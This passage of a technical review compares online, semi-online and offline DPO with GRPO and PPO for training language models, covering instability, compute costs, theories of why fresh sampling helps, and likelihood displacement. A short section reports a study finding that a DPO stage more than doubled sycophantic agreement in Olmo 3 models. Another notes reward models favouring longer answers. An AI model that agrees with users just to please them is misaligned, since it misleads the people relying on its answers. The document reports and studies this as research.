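Online DPO was less stable than the result tables suggest. On math, answers sometimes became extremely short when the reference model stayed frozen, and the validation reward also fell. At the start of training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so preferred solutions tended to be shorter. Answer lengths also formed two clusters, one very short and one very long. In the runs that collapsed, answers shifted to the short cluster, while in stable runs they gradually became longer.

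Refreshing the reference model made this collapse less likely, and faster training made it more likely. This is a practical reason not to always freeze the reference, although Chen and colleagues recommend freezing it, based on their theory, to protect against runaway concentration. The two clusters explain why answers became short rather than long, but not why refreshing the reference made the collapse less likely.

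On math, entropy fell during training with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. The researchers saw no fall with offline DPO, but they could have missed one because they measured entropy on the training responses, which the current offline model had not written. Entropy fell less on open-ended requests. The researchers tried to prevent the fall on math by rewarding higher entropy at several strengths, but they could not keep entropy stable. Low entropy could eventually slow training, because a model that gives nearly the same solution every time rarely produces both a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

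DPO training also diverged suddenly at times. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by the sum of epsilon and a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. If a gradient is typically 0.000001 and epsilon is 0.00000001, the result is about 0.99, so even a tiny, mostly random gradient causes a nearly full-sized step. With epsilon at 0.0001, the result is about 0.01. They used the larger value for math and the smaller one for open-ended requests. A larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can make up for it.

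On open-ended requests, answers grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher rewards. To account for this, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward. Neither this selection nor the length-controlled win rate stops the model from learning to write longer answers.

### Earlier comparisons with PPO

Comparisons from 2024 used PPO as the online method. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) included iterative DPO in its comparison, with labels from a learned reward model or, for programming, from test cases.

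On helpful-and-harmless dialogue, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. Llama-2-7B's average score from a separate reward model was 0.611 after offline DPO, 0.678 after iterative DPO and 0.718 after PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and iterative DPO, it preferred PPO's in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, and the rest were ties.

On a second dataset, SafeRLHF, iterative DPO closed the whole gap between offline DPO and PPO in safety but none of it in helpfulness. The share of safe answers was 95.8% after offline DPO, 99.9% after iterative DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Helpfulness scores, measured relative to an existing public model, were −2.86 for offline DPO, −2.96 for iterative DPO and +1.69 for PPO.

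Iterative DPO did worst on programming. The table shows the percentage of problems that CodeLlama models of three sizes solved. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs works. On CodeContests, which has harder competition problems, the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten that pass the public tests.

| Model and test | Supervised fine-tuning only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
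|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, APPS competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 34B, CodeContests | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Offline DPO scored zero on CodeContests, where the model often wrote meaningless code. Iterative DPO closed 14% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. But after iterative DPO the model was still far worse than before any preference training, so a method can close part of this gap and still make the model worse.

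How Xu and colleagues built the APPS pairs may explain part of this failure. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none worked, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Before this training, the 34B model solved only 3.9% of competition-level test problems in five tries, so most pairs for hard problems probably combined a dataset solution with one of the model's failed programs. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where the model produced no correct answer. Pairs that preferred an outside answer to the model's own also did badly in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, although there the outside answer was not always better.

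PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With a basic setup and small batches, the 34B model solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems after PPO, far fewer than after iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a gradually updated reference model to 44.4%. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) takes the programming results as evidence that stale data cannot be the only cause of DPO's disadvantage, and suggests that PPO uses information about individual tokens more efficiently.

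The gap between offline DPO and PPO can be small. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data made a much larger difference, with offline DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

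On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led offline DPO by an average of 3.4 points, while the gap between offline DPO and GRPO was 22 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' results with the GPT-4-1106 judge. These figures do not conflict, because the models, reward models and training data all differed, but they vary too much for a single percentage to describe how much refreshing closes the gap in general.

### Reasoning results from 2025 and 2026

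Online reinforcement learning does not always beat offline training on math. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a version of GRPO reached 32.5% on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO was the best method at 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for offline DPO, because the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from its own samples. None of the 20 DPO variants tested on the larger model was significantly better than the standard loss.

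Those differences hardly carried over to other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, the trained task, but by about half a point on average over three general reasoning benchmarks.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured how much of the gap to online RL closes when the training samples are refreshed a few times. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting problem whose answer is one whole number, using rejection-sampling fine-tuning rather than DPO. This method trains only on the model's correct solutions and has no term that lowers the probability of wrong ones. Accuracy was 66.9% after training on samples drawn once from the base model, 70.1% after three rounds with new samples in the second and third, and 77.8% after GRPO. The three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO, or about 30%.

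GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 updates, used somewhat more samples, and also learned from wrong solutions. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences on the remaining 7.7 points. Semi-online DPO also refreshes its samples often and has a negative gradient, so it could recover more than 30% of the gap, but Chaudhry did not test it.

GRPO's advantage in this experiment was reliability. Across all three sets of training problems, it raised the accuracy of single sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. Most of this gain came from difficult problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% of them, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

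These reasoning experiments used small models, and none tested tasks in which an agent takes many steps before receiving a reward. The close match between semi-online DPO and GRPO may not extend to larger models or to such tasks.

### What the developers of Olmo 3 use

Developers can use both DPO and online reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of offline DPO, then online reinforcement learning based on GRPO.

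The DPO pairs for the reasoning models come from other models. Qwen3-32B writes every preferred response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, following Geng and colleagues' delta learning. The developers could not easily collect responses from many models, the more common method, because few open reasoning models existed. They adopted DPO because imitation had stopped working. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter development model further on the preferred responses alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

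They then tested whether DPO was worth keeping before reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The runs that included reinforcement learning used 1,000 steps of it.

| Stages after supervised fine-tuning | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
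| Offline DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Offline DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Offline DPO did slightly better on average than reinforcement learning alone, and combining the two did best. Reinforcement learning helped most with following precise instructions, where DPO had slightly lowered performance. These results come from single runs. The two methods also used different data, so the results do not show which would do better with the same samples. The comparison did not include iterative or semi-online DPO.

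Reinforcement learning added much more to the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 8.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 69.7% to 59.8%. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model kept improving with longer reinforcement learning. On IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, it scored 34.4% after DPO, 47.6% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 68.1% after 2,300. The developers stopped there because they ran out of computing resources, not because the gains had ended.

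An early DPO stage can have side effects that reinforcement learning does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a DPO stage for Olmo 3 with 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a user for the sake of agreeing) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta-learning pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-4.1-judged pairs.

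### Costs

Offline DPO needs little compute mainly because it does not generate text during training. Ivison and colleagues needed about nine hours to train their 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and three days with PPO, plus roughly ten hours to train the reward model for PPO. Generating responses took more than 95% of the PPO training time.

Iterative DPO loses part of this saving. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, but proposes an offline substitute because repeated generation and labeling are expensive.

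Generation takes more computation as answers get longer. Lanchantin and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most runs. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers used seven machines for generation and two for training. The training machines spent about three quarters of the time waiting for data, so generation used about 14 times as much computation as training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they estimated the ratio at about five.

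Running generation and training at the same time saves little when one takes far longer than the other. In a typical Olmo 3 run, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125. Overlapping them reduces the time per update from 1,125 seconds to 1,000, a saving of 11%.

Waiting for the longest answer in each batch wastes more generation capacity. Answers averaged 14,628 tokens but could reach about 32,000, so these waits could leave up to 54% of the capacity idle. Semi-online DPO reduces this waste because the generator can work through all the prompts for the next 10 or 100 updates and wait for the longest answers only at the end. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this advantage but report no running times, so the saving is unknown.

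Online reinforcement learning can also generate responses for several updates at once. Ivison and colleagues did this for eight PPO updates at a time, so the later updates used slightly outdated responses. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Outdated log probabilities and value estimates had made training unstable, so they recomputed both with the latest model for each update.

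The Olmo 3 developers go further and load new weights while the model is generating an answer, so different parts of one answer can come from different versions of the model. In their test, this more than doubled generation speed, from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second, without hurting accuracy. Much of what developers call online reinforcement learning is therefore also slightly off-policy, and differs less from semi-online DPO than one might expect from the names.

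The resources needed to score a response depend more on the task than on the training method, and for a given task online DPO and GRPO need the same amount per response. For programming problems, the Olmo 3 developers ran test cases on a cloud service so that checking would not hold up training. For open-ended requests, they used Qwen3-32B as the judge.

DPO saves memory during the update because it trains on two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group. With eight responses of 2,000 tokens each, GRPO processes 16,000 tokens per prompt and DPO processes 4,000. Developers can reduce GRPO's memory use by splitting a group into smaller batches, but this takes more time. PPO also needs memory for its value model.

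Limited computing resources can determine which method a small team uses. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) compares GRPO with an iterative form of DPO that learns from individual reasoning steps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four GPUs. It recommends the iterative method for long reasoning, partly because generating complete solutions for GRPO takes so much memory and computation that the researchers could not easily apply GRPO to larger models.

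The savings could be largest for agents, whose attempts at a task can take a long time and vary widely in length. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would let a model keep learning while these attempts finish, but they did not test this.

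## Why does fresh sampling help?

Online methods often beat offline DPO even when both start from the same human preferences. Offline DPO trains on the labeled pairs directly, while an online method first trains a reward model on them and uses it to score fresh responses. These extra steps cannot add information about what people prefer, so the improvement is puzzling.

Fresh sampling's advantage is easy to explain when the scores add new information. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs, every fresh response brought new information from either an answer checker or a separate reward model. Explaining the rest of the advantage requires experiments in which both methods learn from exactly the same pairs.

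### A controlled comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. For each dataset, they trained a judge with 11 billion parameters, then used it to relabel all the pairs and to replace human opinion in the rest of the experiment.

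The offline runs trained a language model with 770 million parameters on the relabeled pairs. The online runs trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs and used it to label fresh responses at every update. Both used the IPO loss, which pulls the gap between two responses toward a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The large judge measured quality as the win rate against a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

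Tang and colleagues compared models trained online and offline at equal distances from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. With both methods, quality first rose with distance and then fell, because the models began to exploit errors in what they were optimizing. At the same distance, the online models were generally better. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest leads in summarization and helpfulness.

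Poor tuning of the offline runs does not explain online training's advantage. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths offline, but only one setting online. Online training did use more computation, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

Researchers tested whether the advantage of fresh sampling came from more varied data, better responses, more accurate ranking of responses or the type of loss. They also tested whether the advantage would disappear with larger models.

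### Replaying the online run

To test the effect of variety, they saved every pair and its label from an online run, about 128,000 pairs in total (32 per update for 4,000 updates). Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs. The shuffled run used the same prompts, responses and labels, but the responses no longer came from the model as it was at that point in training.

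After shuffling, the results were little better than with the original offline pairs, so more varied data cannot be the main explanation for the online advantage. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came close to the online one, but the online lead there was already fairly small.

Performance stayed level with a small amount of shuffling and dropped only when the shuffling became substantial. Responses can therefore be slightly out of date without hurting performance, as Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs also showed.

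Better responses did not help much either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both responses in each pair and had the large judge label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly and left it far behind the online model. Both datasets that made Geng and colleagues' model worse also paired responses from much stronger models.

Other combinations worked better when they stayed close to the starting model. Pairing one of its responses with one from an online model after 800 updates worked better than pairing responses from online models after 800 and 4,000 updates. A large difference in quality was not enough when both responses were far from what the starting model wrote. The original pairs were hard to beat, probably because the starting model had been fine-tuned on the responses in them.

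### Does the downward push need fresh responses?

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair, which has no negative gradient. Online training still did better than offline training on two of the three datasets they tested. But training on the shuffled data now worked about as well as online training.

This suggests that the order of the data matters mainly because of the negative gradient. Old responses were about as useful as fresh ones when training only raised the probability of responses, but not when it also lowered it for others. Squeezing could produce this pattern, because early in a shuffled run, training lowers the probability of responses that only a later version of the model would be likely to write. Tang and colleagues did not measure which responses gained probability, so this explanation is an inference.

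The remaining gap under supervised training needs another explanation. One possibility is that the online model keeps producing better responses to imitate, while the offline model learns from a fixed set.

Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a model's responses. The preference models ranked 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline language models, ranking by their own log probabilities, peaked at about 70%. Online language models wrote better responses but ranked fewer than half of the fixed pairs correctly. Among the offline runs, better ranking was not associated with better responses.

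Larger language models reduced the problem but did not remove it. As model size increased from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs came considerably closer to the online runs on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter less for today's much larger models.

### Falling likelihood in both kinds of training

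Tang and colleagues tracked the log probability of the preferred responses in the fixed dataset. It fell in the offline, shuffled and online runs, most in the offline ones. The online runs never trained on that dataset, so the fall there may simply reflect a shift toward better responses.

A fall in likelihood therefore cannot explain the gap by itself, although the larger fall in offline training may contribute. The offline supervised runs trained only to raise the likelihood of preferred responses and still did worse on two datasets, so preventing displacement would probably not have been enough to close the gap.

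### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the advantage of online methods through coverage, which measures how well the data represent the responses a trained model might write. In their analysis, the pairs come from the reference model. It covers another model π with constant C if, for every prompt x and response y,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

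If C is 100, the new model is at most 100 times as likely as the reference model to write any given response. Song and colleagues measure quality, J, as the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Let π* be the best possible model and ε the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. They prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

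$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The shortfall in quality is at most proportional to the reward error multiplied by the coverage constant. For DPO, this constant has to hold for every model that training could produce, but for online reinforcement learning it has to hold only for models near the reference, so the online constant is never larger and can be much smaller. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the online model's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, which is 20 when R is 1 and β is 0.1.

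Online reinforcement learning penalizes drift from the reference model on responses that the current model writes. DPO applies this penalty only to responses in the dataset, so probability can move to other responses without affecting the loss.

Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and people like A and B equally. The ideal model is then identical to the reference model. A model that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time has the same DPO loss as the ideal model, because the ratio of A to B is the same. Nobody rated C, but an online method would sample it about one time in ten and could penalize it.

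Song and colleagues use a similar example to prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. The penalty in their example is infinite because the reference probability of the third response is exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. They also show only that such a model is accurate enough on the data, and don't show that DPO training would produce it.

HyPO trains with DPO on fixed pairs and uses fresh samples only to penalize drift from the reference model. These samples need no labels, so comparing HyPO with DPO tests whether fresh samples help without being scored. On Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B's win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so controlling drift seems to explain only part of the advantage of online methods.

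Coverage theory also allows for useful displacement. In a simulation with 100 possible responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues trained only on comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, preferred responses lost probability while the best response gained it, because the shared features let the model generalize. In another simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but nothing favored the good ones.

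Coverage cannot explain the difference between the shuffled and ordered runs in the replay experiment, because it depends only on which pairs are in the dataset, and both runs contained the same pairs. The order of the pairs must have affected training.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes how coverage changes from round to round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model moves closer to the target and its next responses are more informative. Let C be the initial coverage constant, R the largest possible distance to the target and a the desired accuracy, with R and a measured in parameter space. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, offline DPO needs at least C/a² pairs, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of C ln(R/a) and R²/a². With C at 10,000, R at 5 and a at 0.1, these formulas give 1,000,000 pairs for offline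 DPO and about 39,000 for on-policy DPO.

This result assumes that every round adds new labels that follow the true preferences. It explains why fresh labels help, but not why fresh responses help when an old reward model labels them.

### Is judging easier than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage of fresh sampling to the reward model. They first prove that online and offline training give the same result, making fresh samples unnecessary, if the language model and the reward model can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

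In one experiment, Pythia models were trained to summarize Reddit posts with either offline DPO or one round of online iterative DPO. Offline DPO and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and used the same preference pairs. For the online round, the reward model ranked 25 summaries per post. With the same loss, settings and number of updates, fresh pairs gave a win rate 10–12 points higher than offline DPO, and the lead stayed about the same when only part of the preference data was used. A round of fresh pairs also improved a model that had already completed offline DPO.

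Swamy and colleagues propose that learning to recognize a good summary takes less data than learning to write one. A simple reward model can then narrow the search to language models whose outputs it scores highly, while offline DPO has to search among all language models. As evidence that judging is simpler, they found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the language model.

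They then tried to remove this difference in difficulty in two ways. First, they tested two-word summaries, which are nearly as simple to write as to judge, and fresh pairs improved the win rate by only about one point. Second, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge could predict this score only if it had learned each human summary, and a model that had learned the summary could simply write it out. Fresh pairs did not help in this second test.

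Both results fit the proposal but also have other explanations. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than longer ones, so fixed data can cover them more easily, and errors build up over fewer tokens in short responses. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summaries probably gave poor labels.

The replay experiment is also hard to reconcile with this account. The shuffled pairs kept all of the preference model's labels, so they should have kept most of the benefit, but under IPO they lost most of it. Conversely, Swamy and colleagues' gain came from a single round of new pairs, so it cannot depend on refreshing them continually. The two experiments probably measure different benefits, one from the reward model's labels and one from keeping up with the language model as it changes.

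The implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO are usually less accurate at judging responses than a separate reward model, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to the greater difficulty of learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges this part of the argument by proving that a DPO model can judge perfectly while barely becoming better at writing. To score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ, the model need not increase its total probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly need not rise above three in a million.

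An experiment with Pythia-1B confirmed this. The task was to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-style judge classified 99.3% of new examples correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it could not produce any correct routes.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference in accuracy to DPO-style judges' greater dependence on the exact tokens in a response. Because of this dependence, raising one response's score may not raise a paraphrase's score, and may even lower it. In tests with six models, these judges did worse on paraphrases and translations, but as well or better on math and code. A separate reward model may therefore still help online training, because it can apply what it learned from the fixed pairs to fresh responses with different wording.

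### Preferences that the model cannot represent

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO can fail even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. The original derivation of DPO assumes that a model can assign any probabilities to responses. A real network cannot, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. If no setting of the parameters matches the true preferences, DPO finds an approximate fit that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

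Their example has three responses, called good, best and bad, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. All three start equally likely. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the good response more likely only by making the best one less likely. The table shows the outcome for β = 1 when nearly all comparisons involve the same two responses.

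| Comparisons in the data | Good | Best | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Mostly good over bad | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Mostly best over good | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

In the second row, DPO raises θ to match how often people prefer good to bad, and this nearly eliminates the best response. This happens even though all the labels follow the true preferences and the starting model covers every response, so coverage does not guarantee a good result. Song and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because it requires an accurate learned reward as well as coverage.

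Online reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would avoid this failure, because it maximizes the average reward of the model's own responses, which rises as θ falls. On-policy DPO would also lower θ at first, because two random samples from the starting model are equally likely to produce each of the three comparisons, and with that mix the DPO loss falls as θ falls.

A one-parameter model exaggerates the problem, and nobody knows how large it is in real language models. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence with AuxDPO, which adds a trainable correction to the reward of each response in the data. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The fixed pairs evidently contained more useful information than DPO extracted, but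 the corrections may have helped for other reasons.

### Predictions for filtering and regeneration

None of these papers tests a filter like CHES or BeeS, but their accounts imply different results.

| Explanation | Regenerating pairs should help most when | Filtering fixed pairs should |
|---|---|---|
| The negative gradient needs fresh responses | The model has changed a lot since the last refresh | Help if it removes rejected responses that the model rarely writes |
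| Coverage | The fixed pairs omit responses that the model now writes | Reduce errors at best, since it cannot add missing responses |
| Judging is easier than writing | Responses are long and their quality is easy to recognize | Help mainly if a good reward model selects the pairs |
| The model cannot represent the preferences | New pairs give a better mix of comparisons | Help or do harm, depending on which comparisons remain |

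Deng and colleagues' results with BeeS are consistent with the idea that a filter can pass on information from a reward model. But filtering does not require a separate reward model, since Selective DPO also improved chat results without one.

The limited-model account gives reason for caution with all such filters, because a filter can keep only correctly labeled pairs and still make the model worse. In the three-response example, this would happen if the filter kept only comparisons of the good response with the bad one. Keeping only the pair with the widest reward gap, best against bad, would instead train the model to favor the best response.

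The accounts also disagree about whether the online advantage would disappear with unlimited preference data. Swamy and colleagues expect it to, because the preference pairs would then determine how to write good responses as well as how to judge them. Gopalan and colleagues show that the advantage can persist if the model cannot represent the preferences. The steady online advantage in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment does not settle the disagreement, because even their full dataset may have been far too small for the gap to close.

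## Does online reinforcement learning avoid likelihood displacement?

GRPO, the online method that Lanchantin and colleagues used as their standard of comparison, has a related fault. It samples responses from the current model, or from a copy a few updates old, but training on them does not always make the correct ones more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a prompt x and a correct response y⁺ if training improves the objective but

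$$\ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x) + \epsilon$$

Here ε is a small non-negative constant. If it is zero, the inequality matches Razin and colleagues' for a single pair. With a positive ε, the inequality also covers responses that become only slightly more likely, which is why the name includes "lazy".

### A test with a single update

Deng, Ren and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each math problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem, they reset the model to its starting weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log probability of the correct solutions. Stale data and long training can't explain the results, because the solutions came from those same starting weights and updates from other problems could not build up.

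Correct solutions became less likely for a substantial share of problems from AIME, a high-school competition, with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The likelihood of correct solutions rose very little for many problems in the MATH dataset with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

With all negative advantages set to zero, the update only raised the probability of correct solutions. That probability rose much more than under GRPO, often several times as much on the problems where GRPO had done worst. Penalizing wrong solutions had therefore caused most of the shortfall. But on some problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct solutions gained more with the penalty than without it.

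### Why nearly correct answers do the most harm

With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO contrasts a group of correct responses with a group of wrong ones, much as DPO contrasts two responses. If a share p of the responses is correct, each correct one has an advantage of a₊ = √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −a₋, where a₋ = √(p/(1 − p)). The two groups have equal total weight for any p. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and each group has a total weight of 3.46. As the model gets better at a problem, GRPO penalizes each remaining wrong response more heavily. With six correct out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so each wrong response counts three times as much as each correct one.

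Leaving out clipping and a constant factor, the log probability of a correct response i changes at the rate

$$a_+\sum_{i'}\langle g_i, g_{i'}\rangle \;-\; a_-\sum_{j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The first sum covers all correct responses, including i, and the second covers the wrong ones. As in the formula for a single DPO pair, g is the gradient of a response's log probability. Wrong responses do the most harm when their gradients resemble those of correct ones, which tends to happen when the model represents the two similarly.

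Deng, Ren and colleagues turned this into a score for each problem. It resembles CHES but covers the whole group and keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to one. Among 47 problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the ten with the highest scores included six of the ten whose correct solutions gained the least likelihood. For the DeepSeek model, the overlap was five. Chance would give an overlap of about two for each model.

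The wrong solutions to the worst-affected problems were often nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO gives every token in this solution, including those in the correct list of primes, the same negative advantage. In another example, the DeepSeek model reached the right answer several times but kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit.

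*ANCORA* (2026) proposes a different cause. If there are M possible answers and only one is correct, an ideal update would give each wrong answer a weight of 1/M. GRPO draws only N samples and gives each wrong one a weight of 1/N. With 1,000 possible answers and eight samples, seven of them wrong, each of the seven gets 125 times its ideal weight. The paper argues that the model uses its capacity to avoid these few answers instead of moving away from wrong answers in general.

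This could make individual updates erratic. But GRPO rarely samples any particular wrong answer, so if all answers are equally likely, the excess averages out over many draws. *ANCORA* also attributes lazy displacement to groups with only wrong answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues excluded such groups, which give GRPO no learning signal anyway.

### Weakening the penalty on individual tokens

If the harm comes from penalizing correct steps in wrong solutions, a developer can exempt those steps and still penalize the mistakes. Deng, Ren and colleagues score each token in a wrong solution by how much they expect penalizing it to lower the probability of the correct solutions in the same group. The score is high when the token's hidden embedding and prediction error resemble those of tokens in the correct solutions. In the prime-number example, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

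For each correct solution, the researchers calculate the average influence of its tokens on the group's correct solutions, and they use the lowest of these averages as the threshold for a high score. If a token in a wrong solution scores above this threshold, they multiply its advantage by 2|0.5 − p|, where p is the fraction of solutions that are correct. The penalty on such tokens disappears when half the solutions are correct and is halved when a quarter are. GRPO already computes the embeddings, so the scoring took only 22 of the 522 seconds per training step for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

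In the single-update test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens increased the gains of correct solutions on every problem. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks after full training runs.

| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with token weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
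| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler (harder problems) | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The averages improved every time, but they give small tests as much weight as large ones. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came entirely from solving five more of the 40 AMC problems, while the model's results on the other four tests were slightly worse overall. The formula for weakening the penalty also matters. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplying by p instead gave 40.6%, below plain GRPO. The evidence that token weighting makes correct solutions more likely is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models better at math.

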